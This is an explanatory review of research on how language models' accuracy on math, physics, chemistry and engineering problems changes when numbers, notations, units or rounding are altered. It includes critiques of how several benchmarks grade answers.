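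How many new numbers are added seems to matter too. Most of the variants with one to ten digits replace just one letter and delete the others, while the random variants replace every letter with a two- or three-digit number. All 13 models did worse on the random variants, even though their numbers are usually shorter. GPT-4o scored 32.3% on the one-to-ten-digit variants and 21.6% on the random ones, but the gap was under 2 points for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

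The number of letters is less informative, because although most models did slightly better with four letters than with three, the seed problems with room for more letters were easier to begin with. Across all the models, limits were the easiest topic, at 59.5%, and integrals the hardest, at 42.6%.

### Does running code help?

A model that can run a computer algebra system, such as SymPy or Mathematica, should avoid many mistakes. Shalyt and colleagues tested five models twice, telling them to work by hand in one run and to use Python in the other.

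| Model | Random numbers: by hand | Random numbers: with code | Equivalent forms: by hand | Equivalent forms: with code | Whole set: by hand | Whole set: with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.6 | 59.3 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 16.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.2 | 59.7 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 54.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 62.8 | 38.7 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| o4-mini | 76.8 | 72.8 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 76.1 |
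| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.5 | 62.6 | 84.7 | 73.2 | 78.5 | 69.5 |

Using code more than doubled GPT-4o's total score, and most of the improvement came from problems with numbers. Its score on equivalent forms improved much less, which makes sense because SymPy alone solves only 21.9% of them. The strongest models did no better with code, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did clearly worse.

The researchers explain that the problems these models fail are usually beyond a simple call to SymPy. That may explain why code didn't help, but not why Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 95% to 87% with code on the seeds, all of which SymPy can solve. Gemini may have used the tool badly or relied on a faulty result.

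Computer algebra systems sometimes fail where models succeed. SymPy can't reduce the hard trigonometric and hyperbolic expressions to 1, while the tested models could. WolframAlpha, an online system, gave a wrong answer to the limit with three letters. Neither GPT-4o nor the standard systems could solve one integral, but when the researchers told GPT-4o to simplify it with a substitution before using code, Mathematica could finish it. This single example shows that the combination can work, but not how often it does.

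Newer models that can use their tools more freely have improved more consistently. Snopov and Magai (2026), in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, tested 15 systems on 133 research-level problems, with and without the computer algebra system SageMath. A model could call its tools up to 15 times per problem, look up documentation and revise its approach after each result. All 15 systems scored higher with SageMath, by an average of 9.7 points. GPT-5.5 rose from 67.7% to 75.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 66.2% to 73.7%.

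These results don't contradict ASyMOB's, because the tasks differ. Snopov and Magai chose problems suited to computation in SageMath, while more than half of ASyMOB consists of expressions that SymPy handles badly. The systems also produced at least 4.5 times as much text per problem with tools, so some of the improvement may have come from working longer.

### Do the falls reveal memorised patterns?

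Shalyt and colleagues conclude that the drops in accuracy suggest models rely on memorised patterns. The main reason to doubt this is that SymPy, which has no training data and so can't have memorised anything, also drops, from 100% on the seed problems to 39.2% on the whole set. Of the 13 models, only GPT-4o-mini and the small Gemma 3n kept a smaller share of their seed accuracy than SymPy did.

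SymPy's perfect score on the seed problems is partly a selection effect, as the researchers point out, because they used computer algebra to validate the seeds. A problem that SymPy couldn't solve was unlikely to get into the set, so its score could only go down. But SymPy follows fixed rules, so its results don't vary by chance from run to run as a language model's do. If it solves a seed and fails a variant, the variant is harder, at least for SymPy.

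The inserted expressions may not be as hard for a language model as they are for SymPy, since difficulty varies between solvers, as the hard trigonometric and hyperbolic expressions show. We therefore can't use SymPy's fall in score to work out how many points of GPT-4.1's fall are due to difficulty. SymPy's fall does show that a large fall on this benchmark is not enough to establish memorisation.

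Smaller edits are a better test because they add almost no work. Putting a 1 in place of each added letter leaves the mathematics unchanged and can lengthen an expression by as little as 3 or 4%, but Shalyt and colleagues found that in some cases it caused a relative drop in accuracy of 50% to 100%. Extra length can't be the whole reason, since some much longer variants didn't reduce accuracy. A solver that understood the formula would delete the 1s, so these failures look like brittleness. Some may still be due to chance, because each model attempted each problem only once.

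The researchers also tested what would happen if a model already knew the original problem. They put the seed and its answer in the prompt, then asked three models to solve the variants. The scores rose by these amounts:

| Model | Variants with only 1s added | Average of three harder kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2 points | 2 points |
| GPT-4o | 27 points | 5.1 points |
| Nemotron Super | 43.5 points | 6.8 points |

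A model can solve a variant with only 1s added by copying the seed's answer. In the harder kinds, which had three letters or three-digit numbers, the answer has to change. The small gains suggest that knowing the original answer would not raise scores on these harder variants much, so they remain a useful measure even if the seeds have leaked into training data.

That doesn't show that memorisation caused the falls. Scores would fall on the variants if a model had memorised the seeds, but also if it had memorised nothing and the variants were harder. Shalyt and colleagues regard the gains as a likely upper limit on the effect of seeing the seeds in training. But practising a method on thousands of similar problems might help more with the harder variants than having an answer in the prompt.

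An older experiment more clearly separates the effect of changed numbers from that of harder mathematics. In 2019, Guillaume Lample and François Charton trained a small neural network to write down integrals directly, and it was almost perfect on their test sets. Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, tested it on elementary integrals with different coefficients. The network integrated 26x⁴² correctly but not 88x⁴², for which it gave 8x⁴³ instead of (88/43)x⁴³. Across whole-number coefficients up to 100, it failed 45.5% of integrals of the form kx⁴² and 28.2% of the form k₁cos(k₂x), but none of the form kx. These integrals need only a standard rule and one division, so harder mathematics can't explain the failures.

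For 17cos(83x), the network wrote (1/17)sin(83x), which has the right function but the wrong coefficient. It made no errors on k₁ln(k₂x), where the coefficients only need copying into place, or on kx, where it always divides by 2. Welleck and colleagues infer that it had learned some rules well but had not fully learned to divide one coefficient by another. When the network generated 50 answers for each integral of kx⁴², the right one was always among them, but the network often ranked another one higher.

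This wasn't visible in the network's near-perfect test scores. According to *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026), up to 74% of the expressions in the original test differed from a training example only by a constant or a sign. The test therefore mostly measured how well the network handled problems very similar to those it had trained on. The result doesn't transfer directly to modern language models, which learn from far more varied text and write out their working, but it shows that a system can pass a test of university mathematics and still fail when a coefficient changes.

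Repeated runs of ASyMOB's seeds and its variants with added 1s would help settle the question, because neither luck nor harder mathematics could explain a gap between them that persisted across runs.

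## Does the same brittleness appear in physics, chemistry and engineering?

Models lose accuracy when researchers change the numbers, symbols or notation in scientific problems. The reported drops range from about 1 to 28 percentage points, but much of that spread comes from how the tests award credit. Scientific problems also leave more room for error, because the solver has to choose a physical model, supply any constants the problem leaves out, and notice when a new value makes the usual formula invalid.

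### When a new number needs a new method

Suppose a solver has to find the final speed of an electron that a voltage V accelerates from rest. The electron gains an energy of eV, where e is its charge. Setting this equal to ½mv² gives v = √(2eV/m), and the solver has to recall or look up e and the electron's mass m. At 100 volts the speed is 5.93 million metres per second, about 2% of the speed of light.

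At 500,000 volts, the same formula gives 1.4 times the speed of light, which is impossible. The solver now needs special relativity, in which v = c√(1 − 1/γ²) and γ = 1 + eV/mc². For an electron, mc²/e is 511,000 volts, so γ is 1 + 500,000/511,000 = 1.98, and the speed is 86% of the speed of light. Changing only the voltage has moved the problem into another regime, meaning a range of conditions where different physics applies.

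A program that generates variants must therefore limit the voltage, just as it must limit the pendulum's release angle. Using relativity in the answer key instead would make the variant harder than the original and change the method it tests. The right limit depends on how strict the marking is. If answers may be off by 1%, the non-relativistic formula is accurate enough up to about 6,800 volts.

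Keeping new values close to the originals helps keep a problem physically possible, but doesn't guarantee it. Imani, Moon and colleagues (2026) built *SymPyBench*, a set of 15,045 undergraduate physics problems with Python code that calculates the answers. They typically changed each value by 20 to 50%. One of their examples describes a nucleus with 1.3 protons, probably because the program increased a single proton by 30%. No such nucleus exists, although the formula for the electric field still gives a number.

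Values that are reasonable separately can also be impossible together. In another of their examples, a winch motor draws 17.4 amps at 114 volts, or 1,984 watts. It lifts a 4,760-newton weight 7.63 metres in 19.2 seconds, which takes 1,892 watts. The task is to find the motor's resistance, assuming the remaining 92 watts heat the motor, and the answer is about 0.3 ohms. If the lift took 18 seconds instead, it would need 2,018 watts, more than the motor draws, and the resistance would be negative. *Infinite Problem Generator* (2026) prompts a language model for a reasonable minimum and maximum for each variable. Ranges set one variable at a time would not rule out this impossible combination.

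### New constants, with credit for a clean sweep

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) report the largest drops in accuracy, in *ABench-Physics*. They wrote a program that changes the constants in 100 physics problems, released three variants of each, and tested 15 models. To count as correct, an answer had to be within 1% of the reference. Accuracy fell by 19 to 28 percentage points, and by 22.5 on average. OpenAI's o3 had the largest drop, from 79% to 51%. The researchers conclude that models often rely on superficial pattern matching.

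However, a model got credit for the variants of a problem only if it solved all three, as in the strict score that Yao and colleagues used for competition problems. If o3's attempts were independent, that rule alone would lower its score from 79% to 0.79³, or 49%. For all 15 models, the same calculation gives a lower score than the model actually got, so the rule could produce drops this large by itself. Real attempts are not independent, but the published scores don't show how much of each drop came from the rule and how much from the new constants. o3's average accuracy on single variants could be anywhere from 51% to 84%, so it may not have fallen from the original 79% at all.

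Zhang and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning makes models more resistant to new numbers, but their table offers little support for this. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its general model V3 both lost 29% of their original accuracy, and o3, another reasoning model, lost 35%.

### Random values in four subjects

In *SciDA*, Zhou, Miao and colleagues (2025) make a fairer comparison using 1,000 problems from olympiads and textbooks. Annotators marked the variables in each problem, set a valid range for each variable, and wrote code to calculate the answer. The researchers tested 14 systems on the original values and on five random draws. The score for random values is averaged over the draws, so a model gets credit for each variant it solves.

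All 14 systems scored 12 to 20 points lower with random values. o3 fell from 52.2% to 36.9%, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o fell from 27.5% to 12.1%. Both drops were about 15 points, which was more than half of GPT-4o's accuracy but less than a third of o3's.

Which subject looks most brittle also depends on whether losses are measured in points or proportions. According to the paper's text, mathematics suffered most, followed by physics, with chemistry and biology less affected. The averages across the 13 models in its table do not match this description.

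| Subject | Original values | Random values | Drop in points | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 72.4% | 42.0% | 30.3 | 42% |
| Mathematics | 41.4% | 24.0% | 17.3 | 42% |
| Physics | 31.3% | 18.4% | 12.9 | 41% |
| Chemistry | 34.2% | 22.3% | 11.9 | 35% |

For all 13 models, accuracy fell by more points in biology than in any other subject. Biology also had the highest initial accuracy, and the proportional drops were much closer across subjects. So the results are not good evidence that models are more brittle in physics or chemistry than in mathematics.

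Harder arithmetic explains part of the drops that *SciDA* attributes to contamination. Numbers drawn at random from a continuous range are rarely round. The researchers read wrong answers from o3 and GPT-4o and classed at least two-thirds of the errors in every subject except biology as calculation errors, a category that includes mistakes with units and rounding. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run code reduced its drop from 19.1 points to 11.6.

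The remaining 11.6 points could come from memorised answers to the original problems, which require no calculation, or from faulty variants. The researchers checked that each problem's code ran and gave valid results for five sets of values. This would catch a crash or an obviously impossible result, but probably not a plausible number from a formula applied outside the conditions where it holds.

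### Formula, context or calculation?

A wrong answer to an engineering problem may mean that the model didn't know the formula, didn't see that it applied, or made a mistake in the arithmetic. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes three rewritten versions of each problem to tell these causes apart. One of the simplest problems is to find how much energy a drone uses if it runs at 200 watts for 30 minutes. The answer is power times time, or 200 × 1,800 = 360,000 joules. A perturbed version might describe a pump with a different power and running time. A knowledge-enhanced version would add the formula, and a purely mathematical one would leave only the multiplication.

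In tests of 16 models, accuracy on single-step problems stayed fairly stable when the problems were changed, but accuracy on multi-step problems fell by as much as 11.4 points. The largest drop was for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the relevant knowledge then raised its accuracy by 16.6 points, and removing the engineering context raised it by another 15.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.2 points on the changed problems and gained about 2.5 from each kind of help.

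Zhou, Wang and colleagues infer that the main difficulty is turning a description into mathematics, not doing the calculation. That fits the small models well. But the perturbed problems change the setting as well as the numbers, so they can't show which of the two caused a drop. The purely mathematical version is also shorter and requires fewer decisions, so almost any solver would find it easier.

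Imani and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion by changing the form of the answer. Some of their problems offer four formulas to choose from, and others offer four numbers. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick chose the right formula 95.7% of the time but the right number only 65.2% of the time. When it chose a wrong number, it still picked the right formula for the same problem in 95.0% of cases, almost its usual rate, so its numerical errors were almost unrelated to whether it could recognise the formula. After reading 100 examples, the researchers blamed arithmetic and unit conversion.

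Recognising a formula in a list is easier than deriving it, though. A solver can reject some options with the wrong sign or units, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The two studies are compatible if weaker models struggle to set problems up and stronger ones mostly make calculation errors. An older and larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, did about equally badly with formulas (57.2%) and numbers (59.4%).

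### Does solving in letters first help?

If arithmetic is the weak point, a solver might do better to work in symbols and substitute numbers only at the end. *Symbolic or Numerical?* (Dan, Cai and Wang, 2025) examines how DeepSeek models do this on 193 textbook physics problems from the SciBench benchmark.

One problem asks how much heat is produced when someone pushes a 14 kg crate for 0.50 m with a force of 40 N while the crate slows from 0.60 to 0.20 m/s. One solution calculates the work done by the push (20 J) and the change in kinetic energy (−2.2 J), then subtracts the second from the first to get 22 J. The other derives a formula for the heat, ΔE = Fd − ½m(v² − v₀²), where v₀ is the starting speed, and inserts the numbers at the end. If the numbers change, only the last line of the second solution changes.

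DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.9% on the problems and DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.5%. A language model classified the approach in each solution, using categories that human reviewers had created. R1 and a Llama model distilled from it were more likely to derive a formula first in their correct solutions than in their incorrect ones. V3 mostly inserted numbers early in both correct and incorrect solutions. Dan and colleagues conclude that symbolic reasoning contributes strongly to robust performance.

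They did not test robustness, because they never changed the problems. The link with accuracy could also arise because models find it easier to write a general formula for problems that they understand. The second-best model, a Qwen model distilled from R1, is a clear exception to the link. It scored 72.4%, yet it inserted numbers early in 73.6% of its correct solutions and 57.6% of its incorrect ones. A better test would instruct the same model to solve both the original problems and numeric variants in two ways, inserting the numbers early and inserting them late. Even a perfect symbolic derivation would not protect against a change of regime, since √(2eV/m) is wrong at 500,000 volts no matter when the solver inserts the voltage.

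### Newer models and the size of the drops

The papers that measured drops in performance when numbers were changed all date from 2025, so they can't show how current models would do. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They divided 620 problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics into tasks of 3 to 13 steps, then altered the information given at one step. They ran each original and altered task three times. A solution counted as correct only if a language model and human reviewers agreed that both the answer and the working were right.

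Changed symbols lowered average accuracy from 88.2% to 82.7%, and changed units had about the same effect. The drop for symbols ranged from 3.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.4 for GPT-5.6. The average drop of 5.5 points is somewhat larger than the drop of about 3 points that Hao and colleagues found when they renamed variables in Putnam problems, but some of the changes here made a symbol ambiguous. A problem that uses T for both temperature and time is harder for people too. Claude Opus 5 lost fewer points than GPT-5.6 (4.5) but still scored lower on the altered problems, at 78.2% compared with 80.1%.

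The same study also reports larger drops in accuracy, of 21.5 points when the researchers removed a condition that the solution needed and 44.5 points when they altered the data. These drops are not comparable with those on numeric variants. Unlike the numeric variants, both tests kept the original expected answer, so a model that calculated correctly from the altered data would be marked wrong.

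The table compares the drops that do concern numbers or symbols.

| Test | What changed | What earned credit | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ABench-Physics* | Numbers | Solving every variant of a problem | 19–28 points |
| *SciDA* | Numbers | Each variant solved, averaged over five draws | 12–20 points |
| *EngiBench*, several-step problems | Numbers and setting | One altered version | 1–11 points |
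| Lyu and colleagues | Symbols | Right answer with valid working, averaged over three runs | 3–9 points |

*SymPyBench* is missing because it reports no separate score on the original problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 65.5% of its problems and every version of 42.4% of them, but this gap reflects both the changes in numbers, wording and answer format and the stricter requirement to solve every version. The 42.4% also seems to be based on very few problems. The published percentages match fractions with small denominators, such as 14/33 for Claude and 11/32 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Claude's lead over Gemini may be only three problems.

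A change can also affect a model without affecting its score. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a problem whose answer is a force of 18 newtons, with an irrelevant wall temperature added. A Qwen model wrongly answered 6 newtons at every temperature tested, so counting changed answers would show no effect. But the probability the model gave to the right answer fell by a factor of about ten when the temperature was 18 °C.

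### One molecule in several notations

Chemists write the same molecule in several standard notations, which gives chemistry a kind of equivalent form that mathematics lacks. Here are five notations for the amino acid alanine.

| Notation | How it represents alanine |
|---|---|
| SMILES, a compact line of symbols | CC(N)C(=O)O |
| SMILES with the atoms in another order | C(C(=O)O)(N)C |
| Systematic (IUPAC) name | (2S)-2-aminopropanoic acid |
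| InChI, an identifier in layers | Begins with the formula, C3H7NO2 |
| CML, a markup language | Lists every atom and every bond |

Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, compared nine notations for molecules on eight tasks with 16 models. No notation was best on every task. On a task that involved counting the places where a molecule can form hydrogen bonds, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 81% with SMILES and 98% with CML, and the same change raised the small Qwen3-4B's score from 30% to 79%. For matching a molecule to a description, systematic names were best or tied for best with all 16 models.

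Familiarity doesn't explain this pattern well. SMILES is common in training data, but it was rarely the best choice. MolJSON, a notation that also lists atoms and bonds, did better overall, even though it appeared in April 2026, after all the tested models were released. Raja and colleagues conclude that models are limited by their ability to infer structure that the notation leaves implicit. Models that specialise in chemistry, however, did well with SMILES but much worse with the notations that list atoms and bonds, so they do seem to depend on the form they were trained on.

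However, switching notation changes more than the surface form, because the notations make different information explicit. The (2S) in the systematic name specifies which of two mirror-image forms the molecule has, information that the plain SMILES string omits. InChI includes the formula, so a model can read off the number of carbon atoms instead of counting them.

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) separated some of these effects in three small open models. When the models answered without tools, their overall accuracy was 1 to 6 points higher with InChI than with SMILES. The gain was 27 to 35 points on questions about the formula alone, while the difference on all other questions was between −5 and +5 points. Reordering the atoms in a SMILES string, the closest match to renaming a variable, changed accuracy by at most 3 points.

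Models also often fail to translate between chemical notations. According to *ChemInsight* (2026), they converted common names such as "quinine" into systematic names correctly between 44.5% and 78.8% of the time, and into SMILES between 29.4% and 56.6%. A model could therefore answer many questions about quinine by name but fail one that gives only its SMILES string, because it can't identify the molecule from the string.

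## How do digits, number formats, units and rounding affect answers?

The same number can be written in several ways. One half can appear as 0.5, 1/2, 50% or 5 × 10⁻¹, and a model receives each form as a different sequence of tokens. Some forms lower accuracy, but part of the reported drop comes from how researchers grade the answers.

*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) gives a problem in which a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long, and asks for the total length in metres, which is 36.3. Software that compares only the final number would mark a response wrong if its number differed from 36.3, whatever the reason for the difference.

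| Response | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| 3.41 metres | Wrong method: the solver added 11 and 330 |
| 35.3 metres | Wrong arithmetic: the solver made 11 × 330 equal 3,530 |
| 3,630 centimetres | Right value in the wrong form: the question asked for metres |

Mistral Small 4 answered "3630 meters", which is a hundred times too long because the model left out the unit conversion. This is an error of method, although it looks like a mistake in how the answer is written.

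### Splitting a number into tokens

Tokenizers split numbers in different ways. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, give the example of 922,436.38, which GPT-4o's tokenizer splits into five tokens (922, a comma, 436, a point and 38). Gemini 2.5 Pro's tokenizer splits it into ten, one for each character. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models also give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

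If a number has no commas, a tokenizer that groups digits has to start from one end. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 starts from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 | 45. Starting from the right would give 12 | 345.

The direction of grouping matters when a model has to carry. Suppose it adds 678 to 12345. Grouping from the right splits 12345 into 12 and 345, so 678 lines up with 345. These add to 1,023, so the model writes 023 and carries 1 to the 12, which gives 13,023. Grouping from the left splits 12345 into 123 and 45, and 678 lines up with neither token because its 6 belongs with the 3 in 123 and its 78 belongs with the 45. How the digits line up then depends on the length of each number, which is harder to learn.

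Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested the effect of digit grouping by putting a comma after every three digits from the right, which forced an OpenAI model to group the digits that way. With eight solved examples in the prompt, its accuracy on addition rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. Newer models seem to depend less on the commas. Reddy and colleagues found that some of them did as well with commas as without, and others did better.

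It is less clear whether tokenizers should split numbers into single digits or groups of digits. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* cites controlled experiments in which single digits consistently led to better arithmetic. But when Reddy and colleagues tested four large models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only one that uses single digits, did worst on numbers with separators. The controlled experiments are better evidence, because Gemini differs from the other models in much more than its tokenizer.

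Grouping digits into tokens may also contribute to the well-known mistake of claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, which Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes to tokenization. The tokens after the decimal point are 11 and 9, and 11 is the larger whole number.

### Longer numbers and more carrying

As numbers get longer, multiplication gets harder much faster than addition does. Adding two eight-digit numbers takes eight column sums, while multiplying them by the school method takes 64 single-digit products. For 15-digit numbers, the counts are 15 and 225.

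*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that the strongest models stayed above 50% accuracy on multiplication up to eight digits, while smaller models collapsed at four. All the models failed at 15 digits, though they could still do long additions. A constant error rate per single-digit product is enough to explain this failure. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64 such products, and multiplying two 15-digit numbers takes 225, so a model that gets 50% right at eight digits should get only 0.5^(225/64), or about 9%, right at 15.

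Models can handle fewer digits when they can't write out any working. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without written working, most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but even the leading models can't solve five-digit ones.

The amount of carrying matters as well as the length. In 12 × 13, no column carries anything. In 99 × 99, the tens column adds up to 170, so 17 carries over. *Close enough?* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as carrying increased, at every problem size with enough examples to judge. Even when the small model Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, it had apparently worked out part of the answer, because 92.7% of its 3,542 wrong digits in that column had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit, compared with 44.4% expected by chance.

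Larger numbers can therefore make a variant harder without changing its method, which is a reason for caution with ASyMOB, whose coefficients have up to ten digits. Reddy and colleagues estimate that each extra digit in a calculation lowers the odds of a right answer by about 14%. They first removed 109 problems with numbers so large that every model failed them in a preliminary test, so the full effect is probably larger.

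### The same quantity in another form

Atta-Duncan's experiment kept every quantity the same and changed only how the problem expressed it. A program generated 3,600 simple problems and restated each in up to three ways. The experiment covered five kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs of prompts for each. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost. A negative number means the model did better with the new form.

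| Model | Decimal to fraction | Decimal to percentage | Digits to words | Whole number to scientific notation | Smaller unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 9.6 | −0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 9.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 28.1 |

Number words and percentages made almost no difference. Fractions lowered the scores of every model except GPT-OSS. They also made responses longer. Mistral's typical response, for example, grew from 12 tokens to 109.

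The figures for scientific notation come from a second round of marking. The original software recognised 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10⁴, a form the models often used and the prompt had not ruled out. Accuracy was between 0.5% and 34.7% with that software, and between 88.6% and 99.6% after Atta-Duncan changed it to treat the two forms alike. The low scores were therefore caused almost entirely by correct values written in a form the software did not recognise. Most of Qwen3.5-9B's remaining failures were responses that hit the length limit before they finished.

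Separators cause a similar problem. Much of Europe writes 922,436.38 as 922.436,38, and a reader used to American conventions could read 4.359 as a little over four instead of 4,359. Reddy and colleagues tested their four large models on 336 arithmetic problems in six formats. In their statistical model of the results, the odds of a right answer with the European format were about a tenth of those with the American format. With the French format, which uses thin spaces and a decimal comma, the odds were about a quarter of those with the American format.

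However, these estimates include tests in which the answer had to be in the same format as the question. When the tests accepted answers in any format, most of the large models handled the unfamiliar formats nearly as well as plain numbers. Adding two solved examples to the prompt also raised accuracy by 20 to 60%. The researchers conclude that the models could often do the calculation but could not write the result in the required format. They also found that groups of digits separated by points often appear in training data as internet addresses, which involve no arithmetic.

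### Fractions and decimals in Bengali

In *GSM-Plus-BN*, Paul, Karim and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect from changing the form of numbers. They translated school problems and eight kinds of variants into Bengali, then tested six open models on 1,000 originals and 8,000 variants. With a plain prompt, the models solved between 24.5% and 78.1% of the variants that converted numbers between integers, decimals and fractions. When the prompt asked for step-by-step working, the range was 52.6% to 79.5%.

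On average, only two kinds of change were harder. One added an operation to the problem, and the other removed necessary information, so the right response was to point out what was missing.

The original problems are a poor baseline for these scores. With the plain prompt, Qwen3-32B solved 14.0% of the originals but 42.9% of the variants with new numbers of the same length, which suggests a fault in how the model answered or in how the researchers collected its answers. Comparing one kind of variant with another is safer. Every model did worse on converted numbers than on new ones, by 5 to 18 points with the plain prompt and by 7 to 14 with step-by-step working.

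Some conversions also add work. One original problem asks how many 15-piece packs of gum Rubel needs for 30 days when chewing 4 pieces a day. In the converted version, Rubel chews 2/5 of ten pieces a day and a pack holds 1.5 times ten. The answer is still 8 packs, but the solver first has to do two multiplications and make sense of odd wording. Paul and colleagues describe the new forms as "equivalent or related", so others may not keep the same value. The results show that these conversions are hard, but not how much of the difficulty comes from notation alone.

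### Units in the problem and units in the working

In Atta-Duncan's study, Mistral lost 28 points when problems used smaller units, the largest loss that better marking did not remove. Of the 301 answers that were still wrong, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. Mistral scored 98.0% when it had to add volumes but 44.3% when it had to multiply a length, as in the problem with the boards, so it had no general difficulty with centimetres or millilitres.

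Mistral's short working may be part of the reason. Atta-Duncan turned off the reasoning modes of Mistral and the Qwen models, but the Qwen models still typically wrote 168 to 205 tokens on these problems and lost no accuracy. Mistral typically wrote 11, which leaves little room for a conversion. The study did not test whether prompting Mistral for more working would improve its results.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, asked 13 models to finish partial solutions to GSM8K problems, after changing the units in the partial solution rather than in the problem. In one problem, Larry jogs for 30 minutes on each of eight days, and the question asks for the total in hours. The altered solution gives the total as 14,400 seconds, which is correct, but the model should convert it to 4 hours.

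Such changes lowered average accuracy from 94.8% to 86.2%, while an inserted arithmetic mistake lowered it by 18 points. The problem itself stays the same in this experiment, so the results measure how well a model recovers from a bad or unhelpful step supplied by someone else, not how well it reads units in a question.

The average also hides large differences between models. Ministral 3B lost 33 points and GPT-4o-mini lost 20, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2. Because each kind of change was tested on only 100 problems, Aravindan and Kejriwal mark only the two largest drops as statistically significant, and GPT-4o-mini's only at the lenient 10% level. They also warn that many of the questions, such as "How long will it take?", don't specify a unit. A model that kept working in seconds may have been marked wrong for a correct value in an unexpected unit.

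### Rounding too early and reporting too little

Rounding in the middle of a solution can cause a much larger error than rounding at the end. The difference 12.346 − 12.341 is 0.005. If a solver first rounds both numbers to four figures, the result is 12.35 − 12.34 = 0.01, an error of 100%. Rounding changed each number by less than 0.04%, but the subtraction cancelled most of their shared value and left the rounding error. The same rounding affects multiplication much less, making the product only about 0.02% too large.

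A program that generates problems can make a similar mistake. If it prints a length as 2.37 m but calculates the answer from the stored value of 2.374 m, the answer key will not quite match the question. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) avoids this by rounding each input first and calculating the reference answer from the printed values.

Models also differ in how many significant figures they report. A problem in *MaterialFigBENCH* (2026) asks for the greatest load a metal rod can bear, based on a graph. GPT-4o multiplied 450 by 128.7 and answered 57,915 newtons. The researchers marked this right because it rounds correctly to three figures. OpenAI's o1 used equally precise numbers in its working but answered 58 kilonewtons, which they marked wrong. GPT-5 also tended to give only two figures.

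The two answers differ by less than 0.2%, so the failure is in the form of the answer rather than the calculation, and it's debatable whether it should count as a failure. Someone who reads 450 off a graph may not know its third figure, and then 58 kilonewtons reflects the uncertainty better than 57,915 newtons. A fair test would state how many significant figures to give.

### What a tolerance hides

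A wide tolerance allows for rounding differences, but it can also accept answers from a wrong method. Nusrat's benchmark covers calculations that medical physicists make for radiation treatment. In one of them, the machine setting needs a correction for distance, and leaving it out makes the result 3.0% too high. If the right setting is 200 units, the uncorrected answer is 206, which passes at a 5% tolerance but fails at the 1% Nusrat allows for this type of calculation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the correction in 19 of 20 such problems, and many of those answers could have passed at a 5% tolerance.

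Tolerances in scientific benchmarks vary widely. Nusrat allows between 0.5% and 2%, depending on the calculation, and *ABench-Physics* allows 1%. Dan and colleagues allow 5% on their textbook physics problems. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) also allows 5%, but requires a model to get every quantity in the problem right. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) allows 15%. *CausalVerify* (2026), in which models estimate the effects of causes from data, allows 50%.

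The choice of tolerance can change how models compare. In *WirelessBench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 68.0% under the benchmark's normal tolerance and 51.8% when its answers had to be within 0.1%. A system that checked its calculations with tools fell only from 84.6% to 79.1%, so its lead grew from 17 points to 27. But in *CausalVerify*, the models ranked in the same order at every tolerance from 10% to 100%, and about 14% of the completed analyses were wrong even at 100%.

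Tolerance also affects comparisons between seed problems and numeric variants. An answer rounded to three significant figures is at most 0.5% off, but one rounded to two can be off by nearly 5%. With a 1% tolerance, a model that always gives two figures will pass a seed problem whose answer is exactly 12 and fail a variant whose answer is 12.4, even if its method and arithmetic are equally good on both. Randomly generated variants rarely have the tidy answers that are common in textbook problems, so some of the reported drops may come from rounding.

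A grading rule based on decimal places can accept one answer and reject a more accurate one. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) accepts an error of 0.05 if a model gives one decimal place and 0.005 if it gives two. If the true value is 10.68, the answer 10.7 passes and the closer answer 10.67 fails. *QCBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) marked the same chemistry answers with a rule that considers decimal places and with a program that looks for exact matches. Exact matching, supposedly the stricter method, lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 20.2% to 17.5% but raised Grok-4's from 43.3% to 46.1%.

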